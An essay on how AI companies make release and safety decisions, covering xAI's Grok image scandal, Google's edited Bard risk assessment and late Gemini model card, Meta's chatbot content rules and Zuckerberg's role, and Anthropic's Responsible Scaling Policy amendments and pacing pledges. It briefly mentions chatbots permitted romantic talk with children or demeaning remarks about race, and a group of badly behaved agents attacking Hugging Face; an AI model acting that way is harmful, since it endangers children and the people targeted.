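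xAI now says it may run further evaluations if a model's "integrations into xAI's systems materially increase risk". This addition would have been useful in December 2025, since adding an image editor to a social network fits that description well. However, "may" leaves xAI to decide which integrations get further evaluation.

### Part of SpaceX

xAI has belonged to SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, since February 2026. In March Musk said that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up", according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. It had also begun hiring for new safety jobs after the image scandal. In September SpaceX released Grok 4.7 with "safety upgrades", according to Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*.

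The clearest change is in disclosure, because SpaceX had to tell investors about its risks to sell shares to the public. The *S-1/A*, the amended filing for the sale, warns that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes carry "heightened risks", including exploitative imagery made without consent. It adds that investigations could lead to the company losing access to some markets, as had already happened. Having disclosed these risks, the company can hardly claim to be unaware of them.

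The share structure described in the filing would give investors little power to act on what they learned from it. Fortune (2026) reported that a class of shares held by insiders would carry ten votes each, giving Musk 79% of the votes with 42% of the equity. The Council of Institutional Investors, a shareholders' group, objected that these extra votes would never expire (CII (2026)).

### One person in charge

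A company with a single dominant owner avoids some of the trouble seen at OpenAI. No one at xAI needed to ask whether Musk or a safety committee had the final say. It was also clear whom lawmakers could write to about the antisemitic posts and whom New Mexico could sue. An owner with that much authority can also fix problems quickly. St. Clair said that Musk could have stopped the abuse single-handedly, and she is probably right.

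But authority was clear only near the top. Employees could change Grok's prompt without approval, and X's safety staff did not know whom to warn. Musk can't check every edit himself, so by Aghion and Tirole's reasoning, much of the real authority belongs to the employees who make the edits.

It also matters whom the one person answers to. Fama and Jensen's exception for owners who bear the consequences of their own mistakes fits Musk poorly. He would bear about 42% of a loss in SpaceX's value, but the share price doesn't reflect the harm to the women and children in the images. Grok's downloads rose 72% in the first weeks of January compared with the same period in December.

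Executive freelancing is hardly possible at a company where the agreed process amounts to the chief executive's own approval, because he can loosen a safeguard without breaking that process. Even a written rule would not bind him for long if he could rewrite it.

Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, propose that the law require AI start-ups to have a safety committee on the board, as OpenAI does. At SpaceX, Musk would have enough votes to choose the directors on this committee, so the law would also have to protect them from removal.

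## Google's Bard and Meta's chatbot rules

At xAI, the usual problem was that no review took place. Google and Meta are much larger, with lawyers, policy staff and ethics specialists, and both completed the formal reviews in these cases. Google's reviewers assessed its chatbot Bard before its March 2023 launch, and several Meta departments approved the rules on what its chatbots could say to children.

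### Pressure to launch Bard

Google announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020 but judged it too risky to release, according to Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a reprint of an April 2023 *New York Times* article. ChatGPT changed the company's priorities. Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) reported that senior leaders had declared a "code red" by December 2022.

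Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, met research and safety executives on the company's Advanced Technology Review Council and told them that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was pushing hard to release Google's AI. Jen Gennai, who ran the Responsible Innovation group and attended the meeting, told her staff in a recording reviewed by the *Times* that Walker's message had been "This is the company priority" and "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." She also said that some of the executives had insisted on keeping their safety standards. Still, council members now knew what Pichai wanted before they raised any doubts about a launch.

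Google scored products in several categories to judge whether they were ready for the public. In December, Gennai prepared her group for compromises, telling them that child safety still required 100%, but that for "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, "we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something" instead of 99%. The stated reason for the lower threshold was speed, rather than a judgment that the product was less risky, which could have been a reasonable basis for lowering it.

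### The edited risk assessment

Google asked employees to try Bard shortly before the launch. One called it "a pathological liar", and another wrote that its instructions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash. In February, nearly 7,000 people viewed an internal request that the company not launch it.

Two reviewers from Gennai's team submitted their risk evaluation in March. They believed Bard was not ready, despite its safeguards, and recommended blocking the release. Two people familiar with the process told the *Times* that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks.

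Gennai told the newspaper that reviewers were not supposed to give an opinion on whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment. She said she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms that needed consideration". She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone. She said she sent the resulting analysis to a group of senior leaders in product, research and business, who "determined it was appropriate to move forward for a limited experimental launch" with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Business Insider's *Two Google employees tried to stop the company from launching Bard* (2023) included a very similar statement.

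Gennai gives a reason for leaving out the recommendation and does not deny removing it. The dispute is over severity, and both accounts could be true, since an editor can add risks to a list while describing the existing ones as less serious. Bloomberg's sources said she "overruled" the evaluation, but they may be the same people who spoke to the *Times*. Comparing the two versions of the document would settle the dispute.

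If the sources are right, the edit was worse than an ordinary override, because the leaders who approved Bard may never have known about the recommendation not to launch. A senior leader who reads "do not launch" and launches anyway has to take responsibility for disagreeing.

The effect of a missing recommendation depends on how readers interpret its absence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaders think there is a 30% chance a product isn't ready, and that reviewers recommend blocking 80% of unready products and 10% of ready ones.

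| What the leaders see | Chance that the product isn't ready |
|---|---|
| A recommendation to block | 77% |
| No recommendation, and they know reviewers weren't allowed to make one | 30% |
| No recommendation, and they think reviewers were free to make one | 9% |

In the last case, the edit turns a warning into reassurance. It is not known which of these beliefs Bard's approvers held. Given what Walker had told the council, they might have launched it anyway, but if they had seen the recommendation, they would at least have had to explain why the reviewers were wrong.

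### What "experiment" meant

Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March 2023. It said it had released the chatbot as a limited experiment because of internal debates, and a spokesperson told Business Insider that users recognised the release as conservative, "with significant caution and limits". The "limited experiment" label meant fewer users at first, warnings on the product and continued training.

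If Gennai described the rule correctly, whoever called Bard an experiment also reduced the reviewers' authority, perhaps without intending to. The two reviewers apparently didn't know that they couldn't recommend against launching Bard. The rule may have been new, or nobody may have told them that Bard fell under it.

Employees told Bloomberg that Google called the products experiments because its leaders had decided the public might then forgive their shortcomings. This is compatible with Google's explanation, since a company can want both to launch cautiously and to be forgiven for a product's flaws.

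Bard received a review, but two employees said that ethics reviews of Google's products were almost entirely voluntary, except for work in sensitive areas such as biometrics or children and some reviews by its cloud business. Product teams could therefore often skip a review if they expected an unfavorable result.

Gennai's group carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023, including Bard's, according to a Wired report summarised by OODA Loop. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reported that early in 2024 she left her role and Google split up the group, moving 90% of it into its trust and safety team. Google said the work would continue in a stronger form. These reports do not link the reorganisation to the Bard assessment.

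### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its late model card

Google used a similar label two years later, when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental on 25 March 2025. It described the model as its most capable yet but released it without a model card, the short document in which a developer reports a model's limitations and safety tests. Critics said this broke promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit (Nolan and Kahn, 2025).

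Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch on 3 April that Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental had no model card because the company considered the release "experimental", according to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. Anyone could use the model for free, whereas Bard's first release had gone to a limited set of users.

This was a scope decision, because the label determined whether Google's duty to publish applied yet. Google may still have run every test it would have run for a full release and not reported the results. But outsiders couldn't check, and the public was already using the model during those weeks.

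Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. By then it called the model a "preview". Google promised in the card to publish a detailed technical report after the 2.5 series became "generally available", and a separate report on dangerous capabilities "soon". Google therefore had three labels for public access to a model, and the fullest safety information was due only after a model received the last one.

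One can defend this sequence because a model may change between its first trial and its final version, so an early report could be out of date within weeks, and user feedback may reveal problems that laboratory tests missed. But a model's danger depends on what it can do and who can use it, so an experimental model open to the public could help an attacker as much as a finished one.

An AI governance expert called the six-page model card "meager". Google told Fortune that claims it had reneged on its commitments were "inaccurate". Fortune (2025) reported that in August 2025 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" and criticised the card for its lack of detail on outside testing. Google DeepMind replied that it was honouring its public commitments and that its models underwent "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK AI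 Security Institute, the British government's testing body. Google DeepMind did not say in its reply when those checks took place, but Google told *Time* that it had shared the model with the institute only after the March release.

Google has also delayed releases for safety. It held back Deep Think, a stronger reasoning mode for the same model, saying in Google's *Gemini 2.5* that it was "taking extra time to conduct more frontier safety evaluations". AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google said on 30 September 2026 that it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), dated October, is more than 90 pages long and includes sections on independent outside testing. As with OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1, no public account describes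 an executive who wanted a wider release but could not get one.

### Who decides at Google now

Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. Under the company's current safety framework, published in April 2026, a model can be released outside Google only after "the appropriate governance function" has judged the remaining risk acceptable. Google DeepMind does not name that function in the framework. It says that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", and that legal, compliance and safety reviews include ways to escalate a problem.

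These statements may well be true inside the company. But as Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* points out, the framework doesn't say who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree, both of which were at issue with Bard.

The framework defines its scope more carefully than the label "experimental" did. Google must assess a new frontier model's dangerous capabilities before first releasing it to anyone outside the company. It can make an exception for a "low-risk" deployment, which the glossary limits to small, private releases to particular groups. A free release to the whole public, like that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, would not qualify, whatever Google called it. However, the rule does not require Google to publish the assessment's results by launch day.

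### The rules Meta approved

In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document, more than 200 pages long, set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable behaviour when building and training the company's chatbots. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it.

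The rules let a chatbot hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child but not describe sexual acts to one during roleplay, according to a passage quoted in *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*. They also allowed a chatbot to describe a child's attractiveness, and gave "your youthful form is a work of art" as an example, according to Global News. The rules set the outer limit of what a chatbot could say, and the document noted that they did not necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" answers.

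Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It said that after Reuters sent questions that month, it had removed the parts that let chatbots flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children. A representative called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which prohibit content that sexualises children. According to PC Gamer, Meta did not comment on another rule, which allowed chatbots to demean people based on characteristics such as race.

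Meta's explanation is hard to reconcile with the list of approvals. If the examples contradicted company policy, then lawyers, policy staff, engineers and an ethicist all approved a document that violated it, and the contradiction remained until a journalist asked. Meta didn't say in its statement who wrote the examples or who should have caught them.

The approvers may never have read those pages closely. Suppose that four people each study a random half of a 200-page document and skim the rest. The chance that all four skim any given page is one in 16, so about 12 pages would get no careful reading from anyone, despite the four approvals. A lawyer might also look only for legal exposure, and an engineer only for rules that software can apply. Each could approve in good faith without asking whether a machine should talk to a child this way.

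A weakness of this explanation is that reviewers would be most likely to read the pages with rules about children and sex. The approvers may instead have read and accepted them. The document allowed romance but not explicit sex, and people who spend weeks deciding exactly what to allow can lose sight of how the permitted content looks to everyone else.

The approvals don't show which happened. A list of departments can show that nobody blocked the document, but RACI usually requires one accountable person so that somebody has to answer for all of it. Senator Edward Markey, who had already written to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the company's chatbots in September 2023, complained that Meta revised the rules only after Reuters exposed them.

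### What the New Mexico records say about Zuckerberg

More evidence about Meta's decisions came from a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram. At a hearing in November 2025, the state won a dispute over whether to include records on Meta's chatbots, according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025). IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg Overruled His Own Safety Experts to Keep 'Romantic' AI Chatbots Online* reported that internal emails and messages became public on 26 January 2026.

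Zuckerberg thought the chatbots should be "less restrictive than proposed", according to a summary of a meeting on 20 February 2024. DZRH reported that the summary described him as wanting to frame the issue around "general principles of choice and non-censorship" and let adults have "racier conversation on topics like sex". But he also wanted to block explicit conversations for younger teenagers and stop adults from using "U18 AIs for romance purposes", according to records cited in Aaj TV's *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says*.

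In messages from March 2024, two employees discussed Zuckerberg's rejection of parental controls for the chatbots. One wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off" but that the leaders of the generative AI group had pushed back, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*. The employees also mentioned work on "Romance AI chatbots" that people under 18 would be able to use. Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, warned that sexual conversations could become a dominant use of the chatbots among teenagers.

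Zuckerberg wrote none of the disclosed messages, as Storyboard18's *Mark Zuckerberg overruled safety teams on teen access to sexualized AI chatbots* noted. The meeting summary is someone else's account of his views, and the March messages are employees' reports of a decision they may have heard about from others. These records are weaker evidence than an instruction from Zuckerberg would be, but better than a recollection years later, because people wrote them at the time and for their colleagues.

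Meta spokesman Andy Stone accused the state of relying on selected documents and said that even these "clearly show" Zuckerberg directing that explicit AIs should not be available to younger users, and that adults should not be able to create under-18 AIs for romantic purposes. The meeting summary supports him on both points. But it doesn't rebut the complaint about parental controls, and a ban on explicit conversations would still allow romantic ones.

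The content standards set a similar limit, permitting romance with a child and forbidding descriptions of sexual acts. The drafters may have been following what they understood Zuckerberg to want, or they may have reached the same limit independently. No disclosed record connects him to the wording. If he did influence it, the departments that approved the document were ratifying a choice he had largely made, and their approvals provided little independent control.

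On this evidence, Zuckerberg was not freelancing. Staff proposed tighter limits, he preferred looser ones, and a chief executive normally has the right to settle such a disagreement. The records show at most that he overrode his staff, which could be unwise even if he had the authority to do it.

Internal tests suggest that Meta also had trouble enforcing its rules. Damon McCoy, a professor who testified as an expert for New Mexico, said Meta's own tests found that its chatbots violated content policies up to 67% of the time, according to NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. That figure was the worst result, so the typical rate was presumably lower.

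### Where the case stands

In March 2026 a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million after finding that the company had knowingly damaged children's mental health and hidden what it knew about child sexual exploitation on Facebook and Instagram. On 6 August Judge Bryan Biedscheid added $567 million and ordered new protections, including restrictions on AI chatbots and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18 (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). The measures will last five years (Sinkewicz, 2026, *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections*). They apply only in New Mexico, and the judge set no deadline for introducing them.

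Meta said that it would appeal and remained "confident in our record of protecting teens online". The two penalties total $942 million, and Meta's 2025 profit was about $60 billion, according to Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). The penalties equal less than six days' profit. The jury's findings concern the company's conduct towards children in general and don't establish who was responsible for the chatbot standards.

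### Altered warnings and shared approvals

At Google, the reviewers assessing Bard reached a clear conclusion, but their manager, Gennai, reportedly removed it before the assessment went to the leaders who decided. Adding more approvers would not have helped, because they would all have read the same edited version. It would have been better to send the leaders the original along with Gennai's corrections. She could still have argued that the reviewers were wrong or had exceeded their role, and the leaders could have judged for themselves.

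Nobody is known to have altered a warning about Meta's standards, and every approver could read the objectionable rules in the document. Meta needed a named person who would have to defend each rule and could not answer a reporter's question by pointing to other departments. That person might have refused to approve the passage on romantic conversations, or at least asked the chief executive to approve it explicitly.

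Neither remedy would have stopped a determined chief executive. Pichai's wish to launch was well known at Google, and the employees' messages suggest that Zuckerberg's view prevailed at Meta over staff who wanted parental controls. But either one would have made it harder for a leader to get the result he wanted without taking responsibility for it.

New Mexico proposed a stronger check in April 2026. It asked the court to appoint a child safety monitor, paid for by Meta, who could investigate the company's internal systems, receive confidential reports from employees and publish findings, according to Fortune (2026). Meta called the state's focus on a single platform "misguided" and said the state's demands would infringe on parents' rights. The monitor could hear a reviewer's warning before a manager edited it, but Meta's executives or a judge would still have to act on it.

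## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, chief executive and trust

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) the decision on whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. Google doesn't name who makes this decision. Anthropic's policy also defines roles in the process for the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. No other frontier developer has published such a detailed set of named roles.

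Anthropic has also revised the policy eight times since September 2023, so whether it binds the people who wrote it depends a good deal on how easily they can change it.

### Who can block a release

| Who | Part in a release under the July 2026 policy | Power to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| RSO | Approves the risk report and the plans based on it | Can withhold approval |
| Chief executive | Approves the same report and plans | Can withhold approval |
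| Board | Usually hears afterwards, but in special cases must approve the report | Can refuse in those cases, and otherwise can overrule or replace the chief executive |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Usually hears afterwards, but in special cases must approve the report | Can refuse in those cases, and otherwise must act through the directors it elects |

The special cases are those in which Anthropic relies partly on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar dangers. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls this a marginal risk assessment.

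A company whose model is well ahead of its rivals' can't argue that their models are just as dangerous, so it has to argue that its own model is safe enough in itself. If the RSO and the chief executive accept that argument, they can proceed without anyone else's approval. The extra approvals therefore apply when Anthropic's competitors already have equally dangerous models, but not necessarily when Anthropic is the first to develop one.

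In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the right to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers, and promised it regular briefings. None of these is a veto, but an outside reviewer the trustees have approved gives them information that management hasn't filtered. They need it because they meet only a few times a year and can't judge a model for themselves.

### An officer who also builds the models

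Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to train and release models, checks major contracts against the policy, and receives reports of violations. The officer also decides how the policy applies when its meaning is unclear, which includes many decisions about what the policy covers. The policy gives the officer no fixed term and no special protection against dismissal.

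The first two Responsible Scaling Officers (RSOs) were co-founders with senior research jobs. Sam McCandlish held the post for its first year while also serving as chief technology officer, and Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, took over in October 2024. Both had leading roles in the research that produces the models an RSO has to judge, though neither ran sales. Fama and Jensen would recognize the problem that the person who approves a project also helped propose it.

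They also had a large financial interest. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that each of the seven co-founders owned about 240 million shares when Anthropic filed to go public. That is about 1.4% of the company, going by the size of another holding in the article, and would be worth about $21 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation Reuters expected. The co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would still leave each with about $4 billion.

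There is still a case for choosing someone like Kaplan. An RSO who has never trained a model would depend on the researchers to explain the test results, and by Aghion and Tirole's reasoning the researchers would have much of the real authority. A co-founder is also harder to push aside than an ordinary employee, so Kaplan could probably refuse Amodei something and keep his job. But he couldn't easily judge a launch as if he had no stake in it.

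### The trust and the founders' share

The trust's main power is over the board. It can elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed for its share sale. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company. In October 2026 they were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, a security expert; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. A fifth seat was empty.

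An empty seat on the board mattered more. In *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), the LessWrong user loops worked out that the trust could choose four of the seven directors, but that one of its four had resigned in May and had not been replaced by early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The shareholders' three included Amodei, who could break a tie as chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the company's president.

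For at least four months, the trust lacked the board majority that is its only means of control, and the current version of the policy took effect during that time. The trust could have filled the seat but did not, though there is no public sign that the directors disagreed about the policy or anything else.

The share sale in November also gave the seven co-founders a single special share, held jointly, with 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors the trust doesn't choose. If no majority of the co-founders agrees on how to vote the share, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of public investors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, says the board also has a safety and risk committee of two directors, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. According to loops, the trust had appointed both.

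In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. If he is right, they could defeat the trust by voting, whereas OpenAI's staff defeated their directors in 2023 by threatening to leave. A vote is perhaps healthier because it is slower and more orderly, but it would still let the people the trust is supposed to check remove that check if enough of them agreed.

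### Eight days before Claude Opus 4

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy, admitted to breaking it, and listed several shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and in one area the tests weren't designed to provide the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully less safe, which is believable. It then lengthened the testing interval to six months, saying the shorter one had led to rushed work.

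In the May 2025 change, by contrast, the amendment came first. The policy at the time sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and required ASL-3 for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. ASL-3 included a security standard meant to stop thieves from copying the model's weights.

Under the old wording, the only people Anthropic did not have to guard against were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as employees secretly working for a foreign intelligence service. On 14 May Anthropic extended the exclusion to all "sophisticated insiders". The new text still covered basic insider risk, but Anthropic defined this as risk from people without even temporary access to the systems that process the weights. On 22 May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

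Under the policy, the chief executive and the RSO propose changes and the board approves them after consulting the trust. So the two people who had to approve Opus 4's safeguards were also responsible for proposing what those safeguards had to achieve. Anthropic called the change "a minor revision".

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected at the time. He argued that a company shouldn't lower a requirement just before having to meet it. He also doubted that the change was minor, because nobody outside the company knew how many employees had this kind of access. The number might be large at an AI company, because researchers need to work with the weights, and they are also the people best placed to steal them.

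Anthropic could fairly reply that guarding against such people is extremely hard, and that a standard nobody can meet is of little use. Even the old wording wouldn't necessarily have blocked the release, because if the company couldn't put an ASL-3 safeguard in place immediately, the policy required it to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The rules did place a burden on Anthropic, which launched Opus 4 with extra protection even though it hadn't established that the model needed it.

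### Breaking a rule and amending it first

A breach violates a rule in force, while an amendment changes the rule so that the same act no longer violates it. The difference matters a great deal to the company but little to an insider trying to steal the model weights, which are equally well guarded either way.

If Anthropic had released Opus 4 while claiming to meet a security standard that it didn't meet, an employee could have reported a violation. The company has an anonymous channel for this and a policy against retaliation. Once the standard had changed, an employee who thought the new one too weak could complain but had no violation to report.

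Amendments still have advantages over breaches. Anthropic publishes each new version of the policy, usually with the changes marked, so outsiders such as Greenblatt can read it and object, whereas a breach may stay hidden for years. It would also be foolish to hold a company forever to rules it wrote in 2023 about models nobody had yet built. Some later amendments made the policy stricter, including the one that gave the trust its right to an outside review.

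An amendment looks suspicious when it relaxes a rule just before the rule would constrain the company. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic needed its May 2025 amendment. If it already met the old standard, it could have released Opus 4 first and amended the policy a month later without raising suspicion. If it didn't, the amendment removed a problem that someone would otherwise have had to explain to the board.

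A 30-day notice period for any amendment that weakens the policy would deal with most of this. The May change would then have taken effect on 13 June, three weeks after Opus 4 came out. Anthropic would have had to release the model under the old wording, rely openly on the clause about interim risk, or wait. The board could repeal the notice period, but it would have to do so in public and would find it hard to describe the repeal as a minor revision.

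### From a duty to pause to a freedom to pause

The February 2026 amendment was much larger. When Anthropic introduced the policy in 2023, it said the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outgrew its safeguards. The 2025 text still contained a version of this requirement. If Anthropic couldn't reduce the risk to an acceptable level, it had to impose tighter restrictions, and it could not continue training more capable models until it had the necessary security.

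Version 3.0 removed that commitment. In its place, Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, in which it estimates the danger from its models and explains why it is going ahead. According to GovAI, Anthropic can use these reports to signal that it considers the risk from the whole industry unacceptably high while still proceeding. *Time* reported that Anthropic retained a narrower commitment to delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

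In April, after readers asked about the wording, Anthropic added a clarification that it would "remain free" to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate. Like any company, it already had that freedom. The 2023 policy mattered because it required Anthropic to pause in some circumstances.

In the post announcing the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for it: tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had moved slowly, and one company could hardly achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. The first reason has some support. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling out that the model had reached it required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

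Kaplan defended the change in *Time*, saying that it made little sense to bind the company alone while its competitors raced ahead. His argument is serious, because if a careful developer stops and a careless one continues, the world may be no safer and the careful one loses its influence. But Anthropic also had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, so the argument is a stronger case against making the promise than for withdrawing it.

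Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, welcomed the greater openness but worried about losing fixed thresholds. Without them, danger might grow a little with each model and never reach a point at which anybody had to stop. This seems to me the main weakness of the risk reports.

 A company that compares each new model with the last one, or with its rivals', may find every single step acceptable.

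Under the rules for changing the policy, the chief executive and the RSO proposed the new text, the company consulted the trust, and the board made the final decision. Anthropic's public log doesn't record how any director voted or what the trustees said. Publishing the trust's advice on each amendment would take little effort and would show whether the trustees, who have no money at stake, had objected.

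### Amodei's decisions to slow down

By September 2026, Amodei was arguing for more restraint than his company's policy required. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of badly behaved agents could do.

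Anthropic committed to only one step on its own, which was to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. OpenAI then matched that pledge. The other steps depended on other companies and governments. Mowshowitz likewise took October's share-sale filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down by itself.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced "voluntary and unilateral actions" by Anthropic. One was a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. He said the company wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company also paused the general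 release of new advanced models so that its safeguards could catch up.

The third measure was an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", Anthropic will not use it in research meant to make future models more capable.

It is unclear how far any of this came from the formal process. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's paragraph on the delay, in which he writes that "we" decided to require a higher standard than the company then met. He does not name the RSO or the board, or cite any part of the Responsible Scaling Policy.

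The one hint of a connection comes from Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary, which says the *Financial Times* reported in mid-November that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. If that part called for stronger safeguards, it may have contributed to the delay. But on the public evidence, the chief executive seems to have made the decisions mainly by using discretion that the April clarification had expressly preserved.

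This is not a criticism of the delay, since the policy requires two people to agree before Anthropic goes ahead, not before it chooses caution. But a delay that rests on discretion can also be ended at someone's discretion.

### Two or three days

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

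That is about 6% of the six weeks. The figure is small mainly because Anthropic's researchers keep working in the meantime. They can develop better methods on smaller models and apply them in January, so much of the progress is delayed by days rather than weeks.

The 14-day wait could do more, because it applies again with every new frontier model. Lifland's group estimates that if Anthropic kept it up throughout a period of rapid AI progress, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate a 37-day delay to superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, but they used the AI Futures Project's own model of progress, so their result is not independent support. Both estimated delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which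 is only slightly worse.

Critics who want a real stop find the 14-day offer absurd. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) called it so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. The offer is very small compared with Amodei's own hope of gaining "even an extra year or two".

But these estimates measure lost time, and Amodei's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment. If six weeks of work makes the next model's weights much harder to steal, the delay may be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date. The success of that work is harder to model, and he gave no test in that paragraph that outsiders could use to judge it in January.

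### What would stop a reversal

The 14-day wait isn't in the Responsible Scaling Policy, so Anthropic could go back on it without breaching or amending the policy. Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December, two days after the essay, and the version in force was still the one from July. Amodei wrote that he hoped to formalise the new steps over time. Until then, Anthropic could end the experiment without asking the board or the trust.

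It could also keep the promise in name but lose most of its effect through decisions about what the promise covers. Somebody has to decide whether a model advances the frontier, when its training has ended, and which research is "aimed at" improving capabilities. A team that uses a new model to fix bugs in its training software might honestly think the wait doesn't apply.

One reader of StanislavKrym's post raised a similar question about the pretraining delay, asking whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between training runs and so had given up very little. Another replied that faking a pause would be egregious and that someone inside would expose it. The embedded evaluators have begun work and could probably settle the matter if they are allowed to see the training schedule and publish what they find.

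The RSO has the only formal power that might hold the company to its higher standard. If the January training run falls under plans that need the RSO's approval, the RSO could refuse until the security work is done. Anthropic's public record so far includes no disagreement between an RSO and a chief executive about a model, so this would be the first.

Investors will find it hard to force a reversal, because the founders can outvote them. Amodei also has his own reasons to keep his word. He says Anthropic's reputation for responsible practices helps it recruit, and researchers who joined for that reason would notice if it abandoned those practices. This is the kind of relational contract that Baker and colleagues describe, and it is most likely to fail when a competitor is about to take the lead.

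In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected in September to leaving the pace of AI to the company that was winning the race. Amodei largely agrees that companies shouldn't decide it alone. In his November essay, he proposes a law with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen. Anthropic could make its own 14-day waiting period harder to drop without waiting for Congress. It could write the period into the Responsible Scaling Policy, say who decides when it applies, and require the trust's consent to shorten it.

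## Sign-off at NASA and personal accountability in banks

No frontier AI developer has publicly described a reviewer refusing to approve a release that the chief executive wanted. NASA faced a similar refusal the night before it launched the space shuttle Challenger, and investigators later questioned almost everyone involved.

Challenger exploded 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to close properly in the cold, and hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually called the Rogers Commission, devoted a chapter of its report to how NASA came to approve the launch.

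### Four levels of approval

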